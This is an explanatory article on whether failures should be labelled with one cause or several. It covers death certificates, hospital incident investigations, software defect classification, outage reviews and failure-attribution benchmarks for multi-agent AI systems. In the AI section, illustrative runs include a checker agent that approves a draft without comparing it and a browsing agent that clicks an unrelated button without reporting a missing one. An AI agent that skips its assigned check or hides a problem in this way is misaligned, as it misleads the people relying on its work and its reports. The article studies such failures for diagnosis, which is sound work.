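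Sepsis usually develops from something else, such as an infection or a serious injury, and rules that favour the start of the chain will tend to select that earlier condition. The smaller number would badly mislead a hospital that wants to know how many dying patients had sepsis. But the larger number overstates how many deaths better sepsis treatment would have prevented, because some of these patients would still have died of another condition on the certificate, just as the kettle reply would have failed without its unsupported claim.

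The gap varies widely between diseases. AIHW's *Multiple causes of death*, from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, reports how often a disease was the underlying cause among all deaths in which it was a recorded cause. The last column here follows from those percentages:

| Disease | Underlying cause, as a share of deaths that mention it (2019–2022) | All mentions per underlying-cause death |
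|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer | 89.9% | 1.1 |
| Coronary heart disease | 49.1% | 2.0 |
| Diabetes | 27.9% | 3.6 |
| Asthma | 18.8% | 5.3 |
| Chronic and unspecified kidney failure | 12.3% | 8.1 |

An analyst who had only the underlying causes could not recover the full counts by multiplying every figure by the same number. The right factor for coronary heart disease would nearly double the figure for liver cancer and still leave out about three-quarters of the deaths with kidney failure on the certificate.

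These records usually list several causes per death. In 2022, 81% of natural deaths in Australia had more than one recorded cause, and the average was 3.4. *What Do Australians Die from?* (Bishop, Sheehan and Gourley, 2025) covers 183,131 deaths from 2023 and 605,878 mentions of causes. A table with one cause per death would leave out about 70% of those mentions.

Multiple-cause figures have their own weakness. AIHW notes that the number of causes on a certificate may depend on coding changes and on how different doctors fill in the form, as well as on the patient. If doctors in one region list more conditions, secondary conditions will look more common there. Annotators who are allowed to tick any number of boxes can differ in the same way. Counting only one underlying cause per death removes this source of variation, however long the doctor's list is.

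### Root-cause analysis in hospitals

Hospitals also investigate incidents in which a patient was seriously harmed, often by root-cause analysis. In fuller versions of this analysis, investigators reconstruct the timeline, identify the immediate errors, and then look for conditions that made those errors possible, such as flaws in training or equipment. Each condition is a contributing factor because it helped cause the failure but was not its only cause.

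Root cause analysis permits several causes, but its name suggests one. Wong and Pawlicki (2025), in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, report that practitioners often looked for one cause or very few, a habit known as "root cause seduction", and commonly stopped at a human error without examining what led to it. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations* (2025), a review of investigations in community mental health services, reports that the method is criticised mainly for oversimplifying causation. According to work the review cites, root causes are rarely found in these services, and the method is poorly suited to rare, complex events such as suicide.

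Wong and Pawlicki describe two patterns that a search for one starting point handles poorly. One is a loop, in which staff act unsafely partly because management wrote a flawed procedure, and management wrote it partly because staff had not reported earlier problems. An investigator could name either group's actions as the starting point. The other is a common cause behind separate failures. In a busy radiotherapy clinic, two physicists may check the same treatment plan and miss the same item because both are short of time. A record listing both failed checks would still leave out the time pressure that explains them.

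Investigators may find few contributing factors even when a form has room for many. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) examined 300 reports on incidents at the highest level of harm, 100 from each of three Australian states. Root-cause analysis was the most common method, used in 39% of the investigations. The reports listed 923 contributing factors, with a mean of 3.1 per investigation and a median of 2. One report listed 14, and 70 (23%) listed none.

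Even these figures are high, because Bowditch and colleagues included "lessons learnt", which investigators had recorded as not contributing directly to the incident. Many factors involved several parts of the health system, so the researchers assigned 1,458 classifications to the 923 factors. Almost half of the classifications concerned people, for example communication within a team or a staff member's decision. In 32 investigations, all the factors concerned people.

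Bowditch and colleagues contrast the low median with research on aviation incidents, where human factors specialists often found 15 or 16 contributing factors per investigation. The comparison suggests that hospital investigators stop early, but doesn't prove it, because the incidents were different. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, because an investigator can always add another background condition, and under Rothman's model many of these would be genuine component causes.

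The study also offers some support for single labels. Besides contributing factors, the researchers gave each investigation one primary incident type, such as a fall or a medication problem. After classifying 20 reports together, two of them classified 40 more independently and reached a kappa of 0.95 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). For the finer categories, kappa was 0.82. So annotators can apply a single label very consistently when the question usually has one clear answer, as "What kind of incident was this?" does. "What caused it?" is a different and harder question. One researcher coded each report for contributing factors, and the team settled unclear cases in weekly meetings, so there is no matching kappa to show whether agreement was lower.

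### Whether a single cause makes action clearer

The other argument for recording a single cause is that it makes clear what to do, whereas a long list can leave people unsure where to start. In *Root Cause?*, Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues (2019) argue that most root-cause analyses identify the causes successfully, but that prevention then usually fails because the task goes to people who took no part in the analysis. The first part of that claim seems optimistic, given the 70 Australian reports that listed no contributing factors. If the second part is right, however, a more complete list of causes would not by itself prevent much harm.

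Rothman and Greenland's model gives the argument some support, because preventing some cases doesn't require identifying every component cause. When several causes are jointly necessary, removing any one of them is enough, so an investigator who records only one has still found a way to prevent the failure if someone can remove that cause.

That condition often fails when the recorded cause is a person's mistake. Only 6% of the classifications given to recommendations in the Australian reports were strong, meaning that the change relied little on people behaving differently. 51% were medium and 43% were weak, and the reports frequently recommended training and education. Bowditch and colleagues link the weak recommendations to the focus on individuals. This is plausible, but their descriptive analysis did not test whether investigations that looked beyond individuals led to stronger recommendations.

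Mira Solves and colleagues mention an incident in which patients received overdoses of tuberculosis vaccine because staff had confused its package with that of a skin test for the disease. Presumably the overdoses required both packages that were easy to confuse and a member of staff who confused them. The obvious response is to retrain staff if the cause is recorded as "human error", but to change the package if it is recorded as "packaging", which would also protect patients when other staff are in a hurry.

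## How software engineering classifies defects and outages

Software engineers often classify a defect, meaning a fault in a program, by answering several narrow questions about it, with one answer to each. On a death certificate, by contrast, doctors can list several conditions, but a medical coder later picks one as the underlying cause. Answering separate questions preserves more information than choosing from a single list of causes, although people still have to agree on which answer is right.

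### Orthogonal Defect Classification

The best-known scheme of this kind is IBM's *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (ODC), which Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues (1992) describe. An engineer picks one value for each of several attributes, and together these values should show which part of the development process needs attention.

The defect type attribute describes the correction. It has eight values: function (a significant capability that needs a formal design change), assignment (a few lines of code, such as a wrong starting value), interface, checking (the program failed to validate data before using it), timing, packaging, documentation and algorithm. Another attribute, the trigger, is the condition that allowed the defect to surface, such as a system recovering from a crash or running on new hardware. Severity has its own scale, from 1 to 4.

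The programmer who corrects a defect chooses its type, based on the correction they have just made. Other schemes asked programmers where in development the defect arose. Chillarege and colleagues regard such answers as an opinion survey, because the programmer has to step back and guess about the whole process. Analysts later link each type to a stage of development. A function defect, for example, points to high-level design whether testers find it early or late.

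The correction also helps determine how many defects there are. ODC allows one type per defect, but a failure can involve several defects. Correcting the kettle reply takes two edits, one to change 60 days to 30 and one to add the request for the order number. By ODC's logic, the reply contains two defects and needs two records. A single error that fits two categories takes one edit, so it needs only one record.

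A single correction can still do two things, such as add a check and change an interface. Chillarege and colleagues rely on distinct categories to keep such cases rare, rather than on a tie-break rule.

### One defect on two forms

Suppose the shop has an ordinary program that works out refund deadlines from delivery dates. After a server failure, staff restore the orders from a backup, and some come back without a delivery date. The program doesn't check for missing dates, so it refuses refunds on those orders. Nobody had tested it with restored orders. A programmer fixes it by adding a line that checks for missing dates.

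| Form | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single list | What caused the problem? | One of: coding error, server failure, incomplete data, inadequate testing |
| ODC | What did the correction change? | Checking (something was missing) |
| ODC | What made the defect surface? | Recovery |
| ODC | How severe was it? | 2 |

All four answers on the single list are defensible. If the programmer ticks "coding error", the label doesn't show that the defect surfaced during recovery, so nobody can later count such defects. ODC records both facts as answers to separate questions. It has no entry for inadequate testing, but analysts can look for that by comparing the triggers of defects that customers encounter with those of defects found in testing.

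Chillarege and colleagues found that timing triggered only 12.4% of the defects that corrupted the computer's memory in MVS, an IBM operating system. Boundary conditions (values at the edge of what a program allows) triggered far more, although many people had believed that timing was the main trigger. IBM could therefore expect to find more of these defects by inspecting code than by testing on more hardware.

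Combining two attributes can reveal a further gap. In one design review, for a product that had to work with many others, reviewers found no interface defects when they checked its compatibility with them. Either the design was excellent or the review was poor. The reviewers turned out to have little experience with the other products, so the team held a second review. A count of interface defects alone could not have raised the suspicion that the review was poor. However, these are the inventors' own pilot cases, and they include no comparison with teams that used a different scheme.

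### Whether two people choose the same type

In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) tested an adapted version of ODC with 11 defect types on a project at a German company. Three inspectors worked in two pairs. Each inspector found and classified defects alone, and the pair then met to agree on a final list. One pair had 99 defects that both inspectors had found, and their agreement on the types had a kappa of 0.66. The other pair had 41, with a kappa of 0.82. Developers had sometimes struggled to tell "data" defects from "assignment" defects. Merging those two types raised the first kappa to 0.73 and left the second unchanged.

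Kennet Henningsson and Claes Wohlin got a less favourable result in 2004. According to *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification* (Falessi and Cantone, 2006), they had eight people classify 30 defects from a repository, using their own variation of ODC, and concluded that the classification might be subjective. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects.

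The designs differ in several ways that probably favoured the German inspectors. They worked on the project, and their meetings gave them regular practice in settling disagreements. El Emam and Wieczorek could also measure agreement only on defects that both inspectors had found, which were less than a quarter of the total and may have been the most obvious ones. When El Emam and Wieczorek simulated the missing classifications, they got average kappas of 0.80 and 0.76. But the simulation assumed that inspectors would have classified the defects they missed much as they classified the ones they found, so it can't show whether the missed defects were harder to classify. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

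The German result also says little about classifying by the correction. The inspectors chose a type before anyone had fixed the defect.

Falessi and Cantone ran a larger experiment with 112 second-year students who had received six hours of training. The students classified 24 short pieces of code, each with one planted defect and a comment showing the fix. Students who felt sure gave one category, while unsure students could give two or none. Students gave one category 97% of the time, but only 69% of all answers matched the most common category for that defect, so about 28% of answers gave a single category other than the most common one. On average, two students' answers for the same defect would differ 43% of the time.

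So letting students choose a second category captured hardly any of the disagreement. They were supposed to use it when in doubt, and most had no doubt. Annotators can be confident in one category while another is equally reasonable, so a designer who wants to learn which categories apply should ask them that directly.

*An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes* (2023) shows how this happens. Agreement on the type of bug was below 0.667 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance. Most disagreements across the study's variables came from different viewpoints on related practices. One rater might label a discussion "solution design" because it concerned the implementation, while the other chose "intended usage" because it concerned how people would use the result. After talking it over, the raters accepted one label or both.

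Defect categories can be useful even when agreement between two raters is low. In *Source Code Properties of Defective Infrastructure as Code Scripts* (2018), raters sorting defects into ten categories reached only "fair" agreement with each other, but the resulting categories matched those of practitioners on samples of 50 changes, with kappas from 0.8 to 0.9.

Separate questions can work well with AI classifiers too. The system in *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial case study, assigned each defect a failure type and an origin. A senior manager who had not been involved relabelled 55 of the defects without seeing the first labels. The manager's labels matched 85% of the types (kappa 0.84) and 80% of the origins (kappa 0.76). In a wider review, most corrections moved a defect between neighbouring origins, such as back-end code and the database, and a faulty database query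 might reasonably belong to both.

Engineers disagree about whether a classification scheme should ever accept two values for one question. *An Industrial Case Study of Implementing and Validating Defect Classification* (Freimut, Denger and Ketterer, 2005) lists accepting two values among the typical deficiencies of schemes that companies devise themselves. The researchers built a scheme for engine software at Bosch in which only one value could fit each question. In *Using the ISO/IEC 9126 product quality model to classify defects* (Vetro', Zazworka and colleagues, 2012), raters could record every quality that a defect harmed, such as reliability or usability. Six raters classified 78 defects, with four raters per defect, and the researchers judged the scheme reasonably reliable.

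The two positions are compatible because they concern different questions. A correction is usually one action, so one value can describe it. But a slow page that sometimes crashes harms both efficiency and reliability, and a single value would leave out one of these effects.

### Misfiled issue reports

Even a simple category can be wrong often enough to spoil later analysis. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) examined 7,401 resolved issue reports from five open-source Java projects and compared each report's category with the work that had resolved it. They found that 33.8% of reports filed as bugs had led to something other than a bug fix, such as an improvement, a new feature or a change to the documentation.

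Researchers use such reports to predict which files will contain bugs. They link each bug report to the files that developers changed in response, then count the reports for each file. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective this way had never had a bug, and the share ranged from 21% to 70% across the projects. Among the 10% of files with the most recorded bugs, 16% to 21% did not belong there in four projects, and 40% did not in the fifth. A prediction model trained on these counts would partly learn where developers make changes of any kind.

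These labels were mostly wrong, whereas a forced choice produces labels that are right but incomplete. The menu may still have contributed to the errors. Two of the projects used Bugzilla, an issue tracker that by default offered little besides "bug" and "feature request". In those projects, 57% and 60% of the issues labeled as feature requests were something else. In the three projects that used Jira, a tracker with more categories, the rates were 0% to 9%. But Jira also had an "improvement" category, and 54% to 73% of the issues given that label were misclassified.

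Herzig and colleagues suspect that miscategorization happens mainly because users choose a report's category when filing it, before anyone knows the cause, and developers rarely change it after the fix. ODC avoids this problem for defect types because the programmer chooses the type after fixing the defect.

### Reviews of outages

When an online service fails, engineers usually restore it first and review the incident later. Suppose the shop's website goes down after an engineer shortens a timeout. Requests start to fail, and an old flaw makes the program retry each one without limit, which overloads the servers. An alert that should have warned staff has the wrong threshold.

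| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An engineer shortened the timeout |
| Contributing factor | The program repeated failed requests without limit |
| Failed defence | The alert's threshold was too high |

A review that allows only one root cause would probably record "configuration error". But the flaw was just as necessary for the outage, which a working alert would have shortened.

Lists of root causes often mix entries that belong in different rows of this table. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) is a collection of 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, and its categories include configuration errors, service dependencies and cascading failures. A configuration error can start a cascading failure that spreads through a service dependency. The collection has 911 root causes, slightly fewer than one per report. Operators may also publish no cause. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) sorts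 the causes that Microsoft and Google gave for their cloud events into seven classes, but leaves out Amazon, which specified a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

A study at Microsoft shows what a single category can miss. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, reviewed all 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs large language models. They gave each incident one root cause:

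| Root cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine, the software that runs the model (e.g. timeouts, exhausted resources) | 94 | 60% |
| Infrastructure (e.g. faulty machines, capacity limits) | 31 | 20% |
| Model configuration (e.g. wrong headers) | 25 | 16% |
| Operations (e.g. misconfigured alerts, late detection, poor traffic routing) | 6 | 4% |

If several factors contributed, they chose the one that appeared earliest in the incident summary. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the rule prefers the "earliest/specific" root cause, which may not be the one mentioned first. The difference matters because a summary may well open with what engineers noticed first. If that was a timeout, the first version of the rule would count the incident as an inference engine failure, whatever had caused the timeout.

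A second round of labelling on 31 incidents agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.89, which shows that engineers can apply the rulebook consistently. However, the tie-break rule could produce that agreement even if some incidents had more than one cause. Ranganathan and colleagues acknowledge that some incidents fitted more than one category, but don't say how many.

They recorded detection in a separate field. Automatic alerts caught 115 incidents before customers reported them and missed the other 41. In the table of root causes, only about two incidents are attributed to low traffic or misconfigured alerts. A manager who saw only that table might think monitoring hardly needed work, although it had missed more than a quarter of the incidents.

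They also recorded one mitigation per incident, the first effective action. For 75 of the 156 incidents, engineers took no action beyond monitoring. ODC bases a defect's category on its correction, so engineers using it would have had little information for classifying nearly half of these incidents, at least until someone made a lasting repair.

The share of outages with several causes is harder to establish. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) attributes 32% of its incidents to a single actor performing an operation such as deleting a resource. The other 68% involved several actors or complex automated workflows, with chains of many changes. The 68% figure is an upper limit on incidents with independent causes, since one bad decision can set off a long automated chain. Symptoms also overlapped, with 375 of 520 incidents showing more than one kind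 of anomaly.

### Which uses need a single category

Engineers have practical reasons to want one category, and most of them survive when a form also has room for secondary causes.

Routing is the easiest to keep. One team has to respond first, and somebody must choose that team before anyone has found the cause. A "first responder" field can record that choice, and it doesn't have to change when the review later finds three causes.

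Recording several types per defect would complicate trend charts. Chillarege and colleagues plot each defect type's share of all defects at successive stages. The share of function defects should fall as a product nears release. In one component it rose to almost half by the final period, which suggested that the component needed a new design review rather than more testing. With several types per defect, a team could still plot the share of defects that include each type but, as with death certificates, a line could rise merely because engineers had begun to list more types. The team can avoid a break in the chart by keeping a primary type, chosen with an unchanged tie-break rule, and plotting all mentions separately. It would also have to change some of its statistical tests. El Emam and Wieczorek mention that analysts commonly use chi-square tests on defect types, and the ordinary form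 of that test requires each defect to count only once.

People can still have clear responsibilities if each owns a repair rather than the whole outage. At the shop, one team can restore the timeout, another can limit the repeated requests, and a third can fix the alert, while one person makes sure all three repairs happen. But the shop can't simply rank teams by the number of outages they caused. That would require choosing a primary cause for each outage, and the team ranked worst would have good reason to question the tie-break rule used to choose it.

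## Deciding whether an AI agent's failure has one decisive step

Researchers who study failed runs of AI agents usually want to identify the one agent and the one step that caused the failure. Whether a run has such a step depends on both the run and the definition of a decisive step, and the step can differ between the definitions in use.

Suppose four agents at the online shop handle a question about returning a lamp:

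1. The search agent retrieves an outdated policy page.
2. The writer drafts a reply with that page's 60-day limit.
3. The checker, whose job is to compare drafts with the current policy, approves the draft without comparing anything.
4. The mail agent sends the reply.

The customer receives the wrong return period. Either an up-to-date page at step 1 or a proper check at step 3 would have prevented this.

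### What makes an error decisive

Zhang and colleagues write τ for a run and Z(τ) for its result, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t. Keep every step before it, replace the mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps change accordingly. Call the new run τ^(i,t). The mistake is a decisive error if the original run failed and the new one succeeds. In that case the following product is 1, and otherwise it is 0:

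$$\Delta_{i,t}(\tau) = Z(\tau)\,\bigl[1 - Z(\tau^{(i,t)})\bigr]$$

This is the but-for test, applied to one step at a time. Several steps in a run can pass it, so Zhang and colleagues add a rule that selects the earliest:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t}(\tau)=1} t$$

The lamp run has two decisive errors, at steps 1 and 3, but its label is only "search agent, step 1". The second formula is a tie-break rule, like the order of the category list in the translation guidelines.

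A run can also have no decisive error. Suppose two agents had each introduced one of the faults in the kettle reply, and the shop had no checker. Neither mistake would pass the test, so the second formula would have nothing to select.

The definition is somewhat unclear about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Read literally, this means that every later agent acts correctly. The first mistake in a run would then always be decisive if the task was solvable at the start, even if a later agent fixed that mistake in the original run. If the later agents instead behave as they normally do, they may make new mistakes, so the same correction may make the run succeed on one attempt but not on another.

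### Whether the earliest error is the best one to repair

Naming the earliest decisive error is practical because it marks the most useful place for a repair. Later errors often follow from earlier ones, so a correction near the start gives every later agent better material to work with and avoids the wasted steps. Statistics offices have a similar reason for recording the condition that started the chain of events leading to a death. A rule of naming the earliest decisive error also helps annotators agree, as any stated tie-break rule would.

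But the formula compares candidates only by time, not by what a repair costs, how reliably it works or how many other runs it would help. At the shop, replacing one outdated page would correct answers about returns, whereas a working checker would also catch mistakes about delivery and warranties. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Diagnosing with Insights* that capable agents often correct their own early mistakes, so labels that favour the first mistake can draw attention to minor problems and away from the ones that made the run fail.

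Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, given the agents' roles, in their benchmark TraceElephant. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent has the job of catching such errors, the run is still recoverable until the later agent misses the error. In the lamp run, this rule therefore attributes the failure to the checker at step 3, while the formula above attributes it to the search agent at step 1. Both labels are correct under their own definitions, so a developer can't pool labels from the two benchmarks or compare accuracies on them directly.

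### How annotators chose a step in Who&When

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs. The questions come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of tasks that require web searches and several steps of reasoning. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

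*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the guideline that these experts followed, which differs from the formula. Under the guideline, annotators choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then that agent's first mistake. An annotator who thinks the checker made a worse mistake than the search agent would label step 3 of the lamp run. Annotators have to name an agent even if none made an obvious mistake.

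Ma and colleagues then reviewed the labels of 29 Magentic-One runs on GAIA questions. They considered 14 of them uncertain, for these reasons:

| Reason for doubt | Runs |
|---|---|
| The run contains several attempts, each with its own possible decisive error | 9 |
| Two agents share the blame | 5 |
| Nothing is clearly wrong at the labelled step | 7 |

The counts add up to 21 because some runs had more than one problem. In one run, the agents made several attempts at the task, which makes it harder to choose one decisive step. They had to identify the architects of a Chicago landmark, starting from an entry in NASA's online picture archive. They first scrolled through the archive. The Who&When label marks step 32 of this attempt, where the browsing agent didn't go to the bottom of the page as instructed. They then tried the archive's calendar. The orchestrator asked for a button that didn't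 exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. In the last two attempts, the agents began to work out the address of the right page, but a content filter stopped the language model at step 92.

A run with four attempts fails only if all four fail. If correcting the error in any one attempt would have made that attempt succeed, all four errors were necessary for the run to fail, yet the earliest-error rule always selects the first attempt's error. A team that counted these labels would learn much more about how its agents begin than about how they recover.

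Ma and colleagues also compared how often language models named the same step as the Who&When annotators:

| Model | 15 runs with certain labels | 14 runs with uncertain labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 7% |

The difference is large, but it probably overstates the effect of uncertain labels. Ma and colleagues began to doubt the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, so a disagreement may have made a label look doubtful. The certain runs may also have been easier. According to their notes, the labelled step in five of the 15 is the point where a content filter interrupted the model, which is easier to spot in a log than a poor search strategy.

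Some of the models' low scores came from trouble identifying step numbers rather than judging causation. In the original set-up, GPT-4o named a step number beyond the end of the log in 14% of the Magentic-One runs and 21% of the others. When Ma and colleagues added step numbers to the logs, its accuracy rose from 6% to 21% on the Magentic-One runs and from 15% to 40% on the others.

### Repairing a step and running the agents again

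An annotator who reads a log can only guess whether a correction would have rescued the run. Ma and colleagues built a system, also called DoVer, that tries the correction:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, the model proposes a faulty step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a repair, which changes either the orchestrator's plan or an instruction to another agent.
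4. The system restores its saved state from just before that step, inserts the repair and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

Ma and colleagues count the proposed fault as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed but the agents carried out the repair in at least two reruns, the fault is partially validated if they also got measurably closer to the answer, and refuted if they didn't. All other cases are inconclusive.

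The published Who&When logs don't contain the saved states, so Ma and colleagues collected new failures on the same questions and on 45 further GAIA questions. Of the 234 attempts they repaired, 49 were validated, 16 partially validated, 46 refuted and 123 (more than half) inconclusive. Tests were often inconclusive because the agents couldn't carry out the repair's instructions. The browsing agent had no command for jumping to the bottom of a page and couldn't read PDF files. After the researchers added the command and improved PDF handling, DoVer could solve three of the previously inconclusive runs. No step label could have described that problem well, because the agent would have failed at whichever step first required the missing ability.

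Ma and colleagues also report that several different repairs can each rescue the same run. According to the repair table for two faults, such a failure needed both errors. This finding is the most direct evidence that forcing a choice of one step discards real causes. However, their results count attempts, not runs, so they don't show how often a run had two or more successful repairs.

A successful rerun is good evidence that the repaired step was decisive, but not proof. Agents make different choices each time, so a run may succeed on a second try without any repair. The model that wrote the repairs also had access to the correct answer, so a hint in the repair could rescue a run even if the original step was reasonable. A failed rerun may only show that the repair was bad. In one refuted case, the model wrote that an agent had been unable to find a file, and its repair was an instruction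 to open the file, which the agent had already done.

In a shorter test, Chen and colleagues correct a suspected step and watch only the next three steps, because many runs have deeper design problems and would fail even after the correction. Adding this test to a diagnosis based on the log alone raised step-level accuracy on TraceElephant from 30.3% to 33.3%. The test can show that a correction removed the local mistake, but not that the mistake decided the outcome.

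### What experts mark when they may mark any step

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed the limit of one decisive step per failure. Its benchmark, MP-Bench, has 289 runs from the same two kinds of system as Who&When. Three experts, with between five and more than ten years of experience in AI, separately reviewed every run, which took each of them about 115 hours. They answered yes or no to whether each step contributed to the failure. For each yes, they also wrote down the reason and what the agent should have done.

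Only 16.2% of the marked steps were marked by all three experts, while 56.1% were marked by just one. In et al. conclude that the cause of a failure depends on the analyst's perspective. In their example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and treats an early attempt to write code as the mistake, while another finds it acceptable.

Single marks can also come from oversight. The Magentic-One runs average 33 steps, and an expert can easily miss an error that they would accept if somebody pointed it out. Suppose there were no differences of perspective at all, and each expert independently noticed a share p of the real errors. Among the errors that at least one expert marked, the share with all three marks would be

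$$\frac{p^3}{1-(1-p)^3}$$

With p at 44%, the average number of marks per marked step is the same as in MP-Bench, about 1.6. The rest of the pattern is different:

| Experts who marked the step | MP-Bench | Oversight only, p = 44% |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 10.3% |
| Two | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| One | 56.1% | 50.2% |

So the simplest form of the oversight explanation is wrong, because it predicts too many steps with two marks. But the observed figures could still arise without any difference of perspective, either from a mixture of obvious errors that most experts notice and subtle ones that most miss, or from one expert who marks far more steps than the others.

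A second round would help separate the explanations. Each expert would see the steps that only the others had marked, with their reasons, and accept or reject each one. Accepting a step suggests that the expert had overlooked it, while rejecting it suggests either a real disagreement or a mistake by whoever marked it. The experts should answer separately, since people in a discussion may give way to avoid conflict.

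Even if the experts had agreed on every mark, this would not show that a run had several decisive errors. They judged whether a step contributed to the failure, and nobody reran the agents to check whether correcting that step alone would have prevented it.

TraceElephant's annotators agreed more, although they had to name one agent and one step. Before any discussion, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This may be partly because they could see each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's runs, a developer can't reliably identify the cause from the outputs alone. Some disagreement about causes may therefore be due to missing evidence, and changing the answer form wouldn't supply it.

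There is also reason for some caution about the alpha values. Chen and colleagues write that they divided the failed runs evenly among three annotators, but alpha can only be calculated from runs that at least two people labelled. It is unclear how many of the 220 runs met that condition. A shared tie-break rule can also raise agreement in runs with several decisive errors.

### Failures with no point of no return

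*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) replaced human judgement with a mechanical test. It used simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer, where an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. For each failed run, the test checked after every step whether the correct changes to the database could still produce that state. The point of no return is the first step after which they could not.

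Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one decisive step. The share was 36.4% for the airline and 2.3% for the retailer. In the other 530 runs, the agent did nothing irreversible but left the task unfinished, often by handing the customer over to a human.

The 530 runs may still have had decisive errors in Zhang and colleagues' sense. If an agent hands over a customer whose booking it could have changed, making the right change instead might well rescue the run. A better decision several steps earlier might do so too. Such runs may be repairable at many steps, which makes labelling any one step rather arbitrary. Under the same kind of test, the decisive step in the lamp run would be step 4, because the shop could have corrected the reply at any time before the mail agent sent it.

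Naagarajan and Streif still needed a label for the unfinished runs, so they used the point at which the agent gave up. That point is usually at or near the end, so always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three smaller sets of runs. In two of the sets, 14 of 34 failed airline runs and 13 of 110 failed retail runs had only one step to choose from. On 38 failures with a verified point of no return, the best rule based on position alone scored 44%, about the same as random guessing at 43%.

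Across the agents and tasks that Naagarajan and Streif tested, the share of failures with a point of no return ranged from none to 87.4%, so the 11.1% figure is not a general rate for AI agents. The share also depends heavily on how the researchers checked for such a point. For a set of programming tasks, it was 52.4% when they asked only whether the standard correction could still be applied to the files. It was 7.6% when they asked whether the correction could still make the program pass its tests, and counted a point of no return only if they could verify it by running those tests.

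### Reading accuracy scores on these benchmarks

A score for naming the decisive step needs a comparison with what a simple rule achieves. This table gives the highest accuracies for naming the exact step in Who&When. The figures for a fixed step and for Zhang and colleagues' methods come from Naagarajan and Streif:

| Method | Teams assembled by algorithm | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Always naming the same step | 26.0% | 13.4% |
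| Best method in Zhang and colleagues | 25.4% | 8.6% |
| Bi and colleagues | 38.1% | 25.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 52.0% | 29.3% |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the last row. Its system divides the task into parts, works out what each part should have produced, and traces errors back through the information that agents passed to each other. It scores well above the fixed rule, so it must be using the content of the runs.

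The reason scores aren't higher is less clear. Bi and colleagues found that when GPT-5.1 disagreed with a Who&When label, it often named a later step in the same chain of errors, such as the point where an agent submitted the wrong answer. A model can understand a failure correctly and still be marked wrong because it applies a different tie-break rule. Bi and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

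Their paper also reports 77.8% accuracy when an answer counts as correct if it is within three steps of the label. The runs average fewer than nine steps, so this window can cover most of a run. GPT-5.1 with a simple prompt scored 79.4% by the same measure, although it identified the exact step only 23.8% of the time.

MP-Bench's scores use another scale. In and colleagues asked each model for its diagnosis three times and ranked the steps by how often it named them. They then compared this ranking with the experts' ranking, using a measure from the evaluation of search engines called normalised discounted cumulative gain. If the experts marked only one step in a run, a model that puts this step in place r of its ranking scores

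$$\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

A model that ranks the correct step second scores 0.63, but would score 0 in Who&When because its first choice was wrong. On the runs by automatically assembled teams, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and random guessing scored 0.31. On the Magentic-One runs, the scores were 0.44 and 0.13.

These results show that models do much better than chance at finding steps that experts consider faulty. But In and colleagues also attribute the earlier low accuracies to the single-label benchmarks rather than to the models, which their comparison can't establish because the labels, the measure and most of the models changed at the same time. A fair test would score the same answers about the same runs both ways.

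Bi and colleagues avoided doubtful labels by creating the failures themselves. They took runs that had succeeded, introduced a fault such as a skipped instruction or an early stop, and kept 303 runs in which the fault made the task fail. They know the cause of each failure because the run succeeded without the fault. The dataset is useful for testing diagnostic tools, but it can't show how often natural failures have one cause, since the researchers introduced one fault at a time.

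### A procedure for labelling a failed run

A team that wants to know whether its failures have one decisive step can find out with a modest sample of runs:

1. Define success before reading the log. For the lamp, success might mean that the customer receives the current return period.
2. Divide the run into attempts, with a new one wherever the agents made a new plan. Record service interruptions and missing tools in a separate field, as they aren't mistakes by an agent at a step.
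3. Have two people list candidate steps separately, with access to the agents' inputs. For each candidate they should write what went wrong and what the agent should have done. Then let each person accept or reject the other's candidates.
4. Repair each candidate and rerun the agents several times from that step. Rerun them equally often from the same step without the repair. Whoever writes the repairs should not see the correct answer.
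5. If no single repair works, try the likeliest pairs.
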